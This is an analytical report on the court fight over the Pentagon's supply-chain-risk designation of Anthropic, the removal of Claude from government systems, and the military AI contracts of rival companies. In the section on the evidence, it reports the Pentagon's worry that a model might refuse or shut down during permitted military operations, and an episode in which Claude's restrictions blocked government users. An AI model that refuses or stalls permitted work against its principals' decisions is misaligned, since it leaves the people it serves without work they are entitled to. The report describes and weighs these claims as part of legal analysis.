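Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of the statute, so she did not decide whether the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment. (The Clearinghouse's summary reverses her position by reporting that she thought Anthropic did fall within the definition.)

When a list of specific things ends with a general phrase, courts often read the phrase to cover only things of the same kind. Henderson read "or otherwise manipulate" this way. Because the phrase follows sabotage and malicious tampering, she limited it to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quotes her. She thought the law's legislative history supported this reading because it showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what its restrictions were.

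The majority's definition of "manipulate" also makes the rest of the list largely redundant. Anyone who sabotages a product or adds a malicious function has "arranged, operated or controlled" it, so Congress could have listed only "manipulate".

Henderson was also concerned about the power this gives the Pentagon over other suppliers. If the secretary dislikes a contractor's restrictions, she wrote, the contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She did not believe Congress intended this when it passed a law against threats such as foreign sabotage.

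Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained what it feared. He accepts that such explanations do not settle a law's meaning. The Senate report's foreign examples show why Congress acted, but legislators often write a law to cover more than the problem that prompted it.

A court could also take a middle position and require that a supplier be deceptive, but not that it be hostile. A supplier that secretly limited a military model for humane reasons would then be a supply-chain risk, because the customer would not know what it was getting, but one that put the same limit in its contract would not. This would fit the law's concern with hidden defects without treating every disclosed restriction as tampering.

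### The evidence that Claude was a risk

The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. Katsas's opinion describes how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, and to follow a constitution containing broader values such as privacy and political freedom. A customer can test for a specific refusal fairly easily, but will find it harder to predict how a model trained on broad values will respond to an unusual military request.

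The majority relied on Anthropic's influence over each new version of Claude Gov, even though the two disputed bans were only contract terms in that model. According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that because the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon reasonably feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

Testing a new version before installing it reduces this risk but cannot remove it, because no set of prompts covers everything that might happen in a war.

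The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government's main example was the trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which involved the commercial model, not Claude Gov.

Katsas ended by comparing two dangers: an overly restricted model that shuts down during an operation, and an unrestricted one that "hallucinates" targets for lethal force. He wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance them.

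### Whether a milder measure would have worked

Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended its contracts without labeling the company a national security threat. The majority doubted that the label had done much harm, because the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. The majority also reasoned that ending the contracts would have been just as stigmatizing if the Pentagon had given the same security reasons.

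The second point is debatable, because an agency can terminate a contract for convenience without accusing the supplier of anything. The majority had a stronger practical argument. It accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system.

### Urgency and notice

Hegseth used the exception for urgent cases to skip the usual 30 days' notice. The majority accepted this, partly because the war with Iran began within days of the breakdown in talks.

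Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon had kept using Claude Gov and working with the company. The majority replied that this work was limited, a description that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls seemingly counterfactual. Continued use does not completely rule out urgency, because the Pentagon could have wanted to stop adding Claude to new systems immediately while needing months to remove it from existing ones. But it gave itself 180 days for the removal, and waiting for Anthropic's answer would have added about 30 days.

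The majority also treated procedural shortfalls as harmless, because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Anthropic's later petition quotes these words, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The June decision partly supports the majority's conclusion, since the Pentagon read Anthropic's objections and did not change its mind. But officials who have defended a decision in court for three months have good reason to stick with it, which is one reason the law normally requires them to listen before they decide.

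Anthropic's due process claim failed for similar reasons. The majority found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had given it a fair opportunity to contest both. However, the company did not see the determination itself until 15 days after the notice.

### How the two courts compare

The two courts reviewed designations that Hegseth had made on the same day after the same quarrel. The table compares their main conclusions.

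| Question | Northern District of California, Section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, Section 4713 | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No | The statutes' wording |
| Did the evidence show a covered risk? | No; nothing concrete suggested planned sabotage | Yes; Anthropic could train restrictions into Claude | Mostly the wording |
| Was a milder measure available? | Yes; the Pentagon could have removed Claude under ordinary procurement powers | No; the Pentagon could choose a clean break | A different view of the facts |
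| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes; there was no real urgency | No; a hearing afterward was enough in wartime | A different view of the facts |
| Were the Pentagon's procedural errors harmless? | No | Yes | Partly the June decision, partly a different view of Hegseth's likely response |
| Did Anthropic's speech cause the designation? | It was a substantial motive | There was no causal connection | A different view of the facts |

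Only the disagreement about intent clearly comes from differences between the statutes. The two laws' provisions on milder measures are nearly identical. Section 4713 gives suppliers more procedural protection than Section 3252, yet Anthropic won its due process claim under Section 3252 and lost it under Section 4713.

The judges also described the aftermath of the Venezuela raid differently. Katsas wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation, and that this left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. In Lin's account, there was only one executive's unexplained question, and both sides agreed that the contract allowed that use.

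### Speech or contract terms?

The courts disagree most directly about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was serious enough to count as retaliation. But he found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

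Katsas relied mainly on the order of events. The Pentagon had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in 2025, even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei called for limits on military AI in his January essay, and acted only when the talks collapsed and Amodei publicly refused to accept all lawful uses. Hegseth's post was full of insults, but it also demanded "full, unrestricted access" and complained about how Anthropic did business. Katsas thought the insults were a poor basis for judging whether the decision was lawful.

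Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same history. She doubted that Anthropic's usage limits alone explained the designation, because the Pentagon had worked under them for two years.

Neither inference is very strong by itself. Anthropic's advocacy and its usage limits both existed for years before the dispute, so the Pentagon's earlier tolerance does not show which of them led to it. In late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon began demanding that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, which supports Katsas's explanation, and the argument became public, which supports Lin's. Amodei's statement of February 26 fits both explanations, because in it he refused to sign and publicly criticized the government.

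The best evidence for Katsas's view is Hegseth's private threat of February 24, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the designation by signing, whatever Amodei had said in public. Michael's memorandum best supports Lin's view because it complains about Anthropic's press statements, which an official who cared only about the contract would have had little reason to mention.

Officials could have had both motives. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, while Lin shifted the burden to the government once she found that speech was a substantial motive. Lin's test is easier for a company to meet when officials had mixed motives, but the difference probably did not decide the D.C. case, because Katsas found no causal connection.

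The cases also differed in scope. Lin treated the breadth of the measures before her as evidence of punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from Pentagon work, which is easier to explain as the result of a failed negotiation. This difference does not fully reconcile the rulings, because Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority also gave weight to Anthropic's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy when it assessed the security risk. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that the company's advocacy played no part. A customer may reasonably consider a supplier's opinions when predicting how the supplier will design its next product. But if a designation can be based on such a prediction, companies have a reason not to voice their opinions.

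### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider the case or all the court's active judges to rehear it "en banc". It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice requirements, that the ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions, and that the majority had ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

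Fifteen outside briefs from groups including former military leaders, civil liberties organizations, and employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic before the panel. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in October, former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians urged the full court to rehear the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. The America First Policy Institute opposed a rehearing.

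The government filed its opposition on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question for the circuit to settle (Foretek). That argument addresses the usual standard for a full rehearing, which appeals courts generally reserve for conflicts with precedent and questions of exceptional importance. The government can point out that this is the only known designation of its kind. But the legal question extends beyond this dispute because the majority's definition applies to every executive agency and to anyone who sells information technology to one.

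Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the court is willing to overrule such panels, but not how often it lets their rulings stand, so they do not give reliable odds. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks Anthropic's chances of a rehearing are better than usual because of the dissent, the importance of the issues and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Lin's ruling may carry less weight than a conflicting appeals court decision would, because she is a trial judge and was interpreting a different statute.

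A majority of the active judges must vote for a rehearing. The court had eleven in October 2025, according to an unrelated D.C. Circuit order, *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025). If that number has not changed and all of them take part, six votes would be enough. Democratic presidents appointed seven of the eleven, which may help Anthropic, but the panel's vote did not follow party lines, since Republican presidents appointed all three of its judges.

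The court had not announced by November 20, when Morse's article appeared, whether it would rehear the case. The designation stays in force while the request is pending, and granting the request would not by itself suspend the designation. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

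## How far was the break carried out, and what did it cost?

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of President Trump's order of February 27, and a month later a court allowed them to use it again. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude and still excludes Anthropic. In court, the company forecast billions of dollars in losses, but its reported revenue more than quadrupled between February and July.

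### The first week

Several agencies acted that same Friday. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, blocked Claude. The director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced on X that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department officials gave instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub", meaning a subcontractor, according to records quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

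On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model. On Monday Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was ending all use of Anthropic's models, and by the end of the week it had removed them from its systems. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks to stop all employees from accessing the company's tools. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any agency-funded project that used the company's models.

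Other agencies were more tentative. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude for Government "until further guidance is received". The Department of Health and Human Services said it would disable Claude and asked staff to find out what depended on it and what could replace it. NASA cut off at least some access, and offices in the Commerce Department removed the products in early March.

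Agency after agency cited the president's order. The court found no documented supply-chain concern about Anthropic at any of them before that day.

Trump had allowed six months for agencies "like the Department of War" to phase out Claude, but most civilian agencies moved much faster. They had probably built less around the model. Many had been able to buy it only since August 2025, when GSA began offering it for a nominal price. An agency that uses Claude mainly as a chatbot can also stop using it in an afternoon.

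### The Pentagon's 180 days

The Pentagon had built Claude into working military systems. In a memo in early March, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks. The court dates the memo March 5. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it March 6 and reports that the systems affected included those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare.

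Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" with no viable alternative, and a unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had to certify within the 180 days that they had complied, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*.

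The Pentagon had no replacement ready. Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, CBS News reported. On March 17 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). A week later the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026).

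Judge Lin's injunction of March 26 did not stop this work, because it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

Hegseth's six-month deadline expired on August 27, which happened to be the day of Lin's final ruling, and Davies's 180-day deadline expired in the first days of September. The Pentagon missed both. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5 an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". A spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement, published in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

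The BBC could not establish why the removal was late. Davies may have granted exemptions for the last systems, or the department may just have missed the deadline.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the phase-out. The most detailed account of how the military used Claude during the war is the BBC's October report, which MyJoyOnline republished in full as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

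Much of the work went through Maven Smart System, the data platform that Palantir operates for the Pentagon. Analysts used Maven to organize satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, then fed the data to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors.

It is unclear how long this lasted. Michael said on September 10 that all Maven and Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago". The BBC's sources, who included former defense officials and contractors, said Claude was still being used in late September for research, intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, and several described it as embedded in Maven. Michael had good reason to present the switch as nearly complete. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and at least one had learned about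 Maven from a demonstration earlier in the year. Perhaps Palantir had moved Maven's main functions while some users kept Claude for other tasks. Even by Michael's account, about a tenth of the classified work still depended on Anthropic after the deadline.

A more recent statement leaves some doubt about whether the Pentagon has stopped using Claude completely. On November 20, CNBC asked Michael whether the department was using it at all, and he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer is narrower than the October statement and would allow some use in cybersecurity, for example. In May he had called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment", which the government as a whole was handling.

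### Mythos and the return of civilian agencies

The March injunction let agencies use Claude again but did not require them to, and some may have waited to see who would win the case. Mythos gave them a reason to return to it quickly.

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 as part of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to the model so they can find and fix weaknesses in software. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited by the court, OMB was soon setting up procedures for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were deploying it. NASA had cut off access to Claude only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, the rest of which was removing Anthropic's older models.

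Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that a federal security team used Mythos to find and patch a flaw that would have let an attacker take over a critical production system. The work took about two days, and a human tester had missed the flaw a month before. Anthropic chose the example and did not name the agency, but it shows why officials who defend computer networks might want the model regardless of the Pentagon's dispute.

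Even then, agencies could lose access. In June, export controls from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers. The company restored them only after the department lifted the controls.

By September Anthropic was planning to offer more to government users. FedScoop reported that Teresa Carlson, the company's head of public sector, said Mythos and Opus, another Claude model, would become available "on the high side", which generally means on classified systems. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would not prevent other agencies from using them there.

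### Conflicting statements in September

In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic", according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. The next day, Michael wrote on X that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and "for the Defense Industrial Base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

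Michael was right about the law, because the Section 4713 designation was still in force. Lutnick was describing the administration's attitude, so their statements do not strictly contradict each other. But the government had told Lin that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", and Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, was now saying the opposite.

Anthropic's relations with the White House improved further. Trump met Amodei there twice around the end of September and called him "great" and "fantastic". Within about a week, the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

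In the November interview, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms did not allow the Pentagon to do what it needed. He cited battlefield management and weapons development, which go well beyond the two bans that Anthropic had insisted on in the negotiations. He did not mention sabotage or hidden flaws in the model in the published remarks.

### The October agreement

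On October 27 Anthropic announced a new agreement with GSA, which in February had publicly backed Trump's order and suspended Claude on its own platform. Agencies get 40% off Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API, which lets their own software use the model. They pay for what they use, with no minimum. The discount applied at once to direct purchases and was to extend to purchases through cloud providers within months. State, local, tribal and territorial governments can use it too. OpenAI's agreement with GSA is similar but offers 50% off.

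Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local government organizations now use Claude, but it did not say how many are federal. It also reported that weekly users of Claude for Government had increased about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. This growth is hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. Claude for Government became generally available only on September 30, so it may have started from a small base. If Anthropic counted February's users after the suspensions, part of the growth was people returning.

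The company also cited an estimate that the discounts would save the government $1 billion. To save that much at 40% off, governments would have to buy services with a list price of $2.5 billion, and the agreement does not commit them to buy anything.

Some Claude models on Amazon's government cloud are still authorized at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which means the Pentagon is still excluding models that meet its own technical standards for sensitive unclassified data.

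The table shows where Anthropic stood in late November 2026, when its request for a rehearing was still pending.

| Buyer or use | Position |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's own systems | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic under Section 4713 and says it has stopped using its products |
| Contractors' work for the Pentagon | The Pentagon forbids them to use Anthropic's products |
| The same contractors' other work | They may use Claude |
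| Civilian federal agencies | They may buy Claude from Anthropic, through GSA or from cloud companies |
| State, local, tribal and territorial governments | They may buy Claude, and GSA's discount applies |

The NSA's position is less clear. The agency is part of the Pentagon, which excludes Anthropic, but the Pentagon has not said publicly whether its October statement covered the NSA's use of Mythos.

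### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic made its most specific forecast in a declaration to the California court. It expected to lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon if all the government's measures took full effect. It put the total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". These figures come from a litigant that needed to show serious harm to win an injunction, though the government did not rebut them. The measures never took full effect, because Lin blocked most of them within a month.

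The forecast must have depended mostly on private companies leaving, either because Hegseth's ban covered them or because they feared the government. Direct government sales were too small to account for most of it. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its public share offering that government contracts brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a republished Reuters report. Even at the much higher sales of mid-2026, 1% would have been well under a billion dollars a year.

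There was no general exodus of customers. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by about the beginning of June, according to Particle News, and to more than $65 billion by July, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Both accounts are secondhand, and annualized figures project a recent period's sales over a year. Weiss Ratings also notes that Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud companies before deducting the partner's share, which makes its revenue look larger relative to competitors'. These caveats would not turn growth on that scale into a decline.

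Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, so its growth does not show that it lost nothing. But the company was short of computing capacity that spring, so some of the contractors' business may have been easy to replace by selling other customers the capacity the contractors would have used.

Anthropic's securities filings are less dramatic than its forecast in court. In its prospectus, the company says that holding to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons has cost it revenue, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). It warns that it "may experience material revenue losses" from the government's actions. The dispute could also do "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan's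 *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026).

Companies selling shares don't want to alarm investors, but they can be sued for hiding known risks, so their prospectuses tend to list every possible risk. Anthropic's admission that it has already lost revenue is therefore more informative than its warnings about what may happen. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of Al Jazeera and Reuters reports, goes further, reporting that Anthropic claims the exclusion has caused billions of dollars in missed business. The article may be presenting the March forecast as a loss that had already happened.

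Investors still backed Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, the most any company had raised in a public offering. Its shares were falling toward the offer price the next morning, around the time of Michael's interview. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon complained about the timing, but the shares were already falling and there is no good evidence that Michael was responsible.

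### What contractors had to replace

Defense contractors began dropping Claude before they knew exactly what the government required. Within about a week of Hegseth's post, ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defense work and were replacing it. The firm's managing partner, Alexander Harstrick, told CNBC that most of its companies had large defense contracts and interpreted the requirements strictly, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. On March 5 Anthropic tried to reassure customers that the designation did not affect work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts, but a small company that depends on one large defense contract has little reason to risk it by relying on that argument.

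The effects extended beyond defense. One Anthropic partner, which had been paying the company several million dollars a year, switched from Claude to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. This also comes from Anthropic's declarations, and the government did not dispute it. The FDA is a civilian health agency, and Section 3252 did not cover the contract. But the FDA's parent department was following Trump's order at the time, so a cautious contractor could reasonably expect trouble if it kept Claude.

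Trade associations told the court about "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among their members. Some companies had to re-engineer products they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. The associations opposed the measures, and the court's account of their brief includes no total cost.

Contractors also had to prove they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. A contractor may know which models it pays for but not whether a supplier's component contains Anthropic's code. Turner expected "a flurry of waiver requests".

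### What the switch cost the Pentagon

The Pentagon does not seem to have published an estimate of what the switch cost, and the available evidence is mostly about time and inconvenience. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed these models "are not just plug and play". Developers adjust their software and instructions to one model's behavior, so they have to test everything again when they replace that model. A former senior defense official recalled "concern with moving beyond Anthropic to OpenAI" when Hegseth first gave the order.

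In Vincent's DefenseScoop article, one current official, who pays for Claude at home, reported doing in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. This is a poor measure of what the department lost by banning Claude, because the official attributed the difference to features missing from GenAI.mil, such as access to the model from an email inbox, and Claude had never been on that platform.

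Michael, who had led the break with Anthropic, told reporters that the transition had "been great". He said that service members using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models, and that Grok was much faster than either, but he gave no test results.

His better argument was that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute. If that model had fallen behind its competitors, the military would have had no alternative. The Pentagon now has several suppliers for classified work, and it might have taken longer to arrange them without the dispute. But it could have added them without excluding Anthropic, and had originally planned to offer Claude alongside the other three on GenAI.mil.

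## What terms did other AI companies accept?

OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use their models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. xAI's agreement became public the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline. OpenAI reached its agreement on the day the deadline expired, and Google followed two months later. OpenAI said it had still kept the two limits Anthropic wanted and added a third. Outsiders can check that claim only against a few published clauses and some heavily redacted documents.

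### xAI and Google

On February 23 a defense official confirmed that xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard, but the agreement's text is not public. The Pentagon was also speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI in case it lost access to Claude, and officials insisted that both companies accept the same standard. One of Axios' sources thought OpenAI was "not close" to a deal, but OpenAI reached one four days later.

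Google amended its Pentagon contract on April 27 to extend Gemini to classified networks, Tom's Hardware reported. Most of what is known about the terms comes from The Information, which cited an anonymous source. The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). The two sides also agreed that the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*.

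Read literally, that wording allows both uses with "appropriate" oversight. Google reportedly cannot veto what the government does. It must also help modify its AI, Tom's Hardware reported. Depending on the contract's wording, the Pentagon could use this requirement to have the model's safeguards loosened.

Google limited its military work in another way, by withdrawing in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. A company can decline to build a weapon without restricting the use of a general-purpose model it has already sold, and the Pentagon had no comparable dispute with Google over the withdrawal.

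### The agreements of May 1

On May 1 the Department of War announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use". They were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA, the AI start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most classified systems.

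It was unclear whether all eight companies were already authorized to run on those networks, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Michael said the Pentagon had deliberately combined open-source models, proprietary models and cloud infrastructure. Open-source suppliers have the least control afterward, because customers can run and change the models without the supplier's involvement.

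In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*) asked the Pentagon for the full text of all eight agreements. She asked whether the terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any of these companies language it had not offered Anthropic. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not publicly released a model.

| Company | Date in 2026 | Networks | Wording on lawful use | What is public |
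|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By February 23 | Classified systems | "All lawful use" | An official confirmed the deal; no text |
| OpenAI | February 27, with additions announced on March 2 | Classified networks, through the cloud only | "All lawful purposes", with further clauses on weapons and surveillance | OpenAI published excerpts; the government released redacted documents |
| Google | April 27 | Classified networks | "Any lawful government purpose" | Press reports based on an anonymous source |
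| The eight companies | Announced May 1 | Impact Levels 6 and 7 | "Lawful operational use" | A Pentagon press release; no contract text |

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI has disclosed more of its contract than the other companies. On February 28 it posted two paragraphs of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". OpenAI would not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

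The contract clauses are weaker than the red lines. They allow the Pentagon to use the system for all lawful purposes. The ban on using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. Neither statute nor the Pentagon's directive requires a person to approve each shot, so the weapons clause adds no restriction beyond the Pentagon's own rules.

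Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, concluded that the only real restrictions were the law and Pentagon policy, and that the department can change its policies "whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, agreed with an OpenAI employee who described the additional wording as "window dressing". *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) quotes both Bullock and Carson.

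A contract clause that repeats existing law can still help a supplier. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that OpenAI generally could not sue the government for violating other people's Fourth Amendment rights. But if the contract also requires the Pentagon to respect those rights, the company can treat a violation as a breach.

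### The surveillance clause

In the first version, the Pentagon promised to follow existing law when handling private information for intelligence, and not to use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. But Fortune (2026) pointed out that existing law lets agencies buy commercial data about Americans.

Altman later admitted that the deal had been "rushed" and had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On March 2, after several days of criticism, OpenAI announced additional wording under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon agreed that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

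The Pentagon gave OpenAI a limit on bought data three days after refusing one to Anthropic, if press accounts of the last day of Anthropic's talks are right. The reason may be how the clause works. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI tied its limits to laws that the Pentagon interprets.

The new clause begins with "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that it forbids only surveillance that is already illegal. Tillipman leans toward that reading. But the reference to commercial data would then add very little, and courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect. This is OpenAI's best argument that it obtained something beyond "any lawful use".

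The word "intentionally" poses a harder problem. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign company's contacts, and the answer included profiles of hundreds of Americans who dealt with the company, the Pentagon could say that it had intended to study the company, not to monitor the Americans. Tillipman notes that the published text does not define "domestic surveillance" or provide a procedure for handling such incidental results.

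OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that those agencies would need what Altman called "a follow-on modification" to the contract before they could use it. The two clauses that OpenAI published in March do not mention intelligence agencies, so this assurance may appear elsewhere in the contract or may not be a contract term. Warren also asked in her letter whether OpenAI's terms were still the same after the May agreement.

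### What happens if the law changes

OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the military would have to keep following current standards even if the government relaxed them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not achieve this. "Lawful purposes" ordinarily means whatever is lawful when the customer acts. Parties that want to fix the law at a particular date use a "freezing clause", mostly in international investment agreements. OpenAI's excerpt does not contain one. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings institutions had agreed to follow "all applicable statutes" and regulations, and the Supreme Court read this as a duty to obey new rules too.

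They also argue that the government cannot bargain away its power to make laws. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a railroad had promised a couple free travel for life, but Congress later banned free passes and the Court refused to enforce the promise. This argument is less convincing here because the new law in *Mottley* forbade what the contract required, whereas OpenAI's critics worry that a new law or policy will permit more. The Pentagon can promise not to do something legal without limiting Congress. And the government lost *Winstar* because changing the rules did not excuse it from liability for breaking its contracts.

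So the Pentagon could probably have agreed to keep to today's standards, but it is much less clear that it did. The original excerpt gives a date for only one rule, the January 2023 version of the autonomous weapons directive, which it cites for the requirement to test weapons realistically before use. Tillipman thinks the date suggests that the parties meant that version, though the rest of the contract could show otherwise. The clause on human control has no date, so if Hegseth relaxed the Pentagon's policy, the testing requirement might survive in the contract while the limit on autonomous weapons shrank.

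The March clause may hold up better if the law changes, because its ban on deliberate tracking has content of its own.

### Who judges a breach

In practice, the Pentagon acts on its own reading of the contract before anyone can object. Under a standard procurement contract, a supplier that disagrees generally has to keep doing the work and claim money later.

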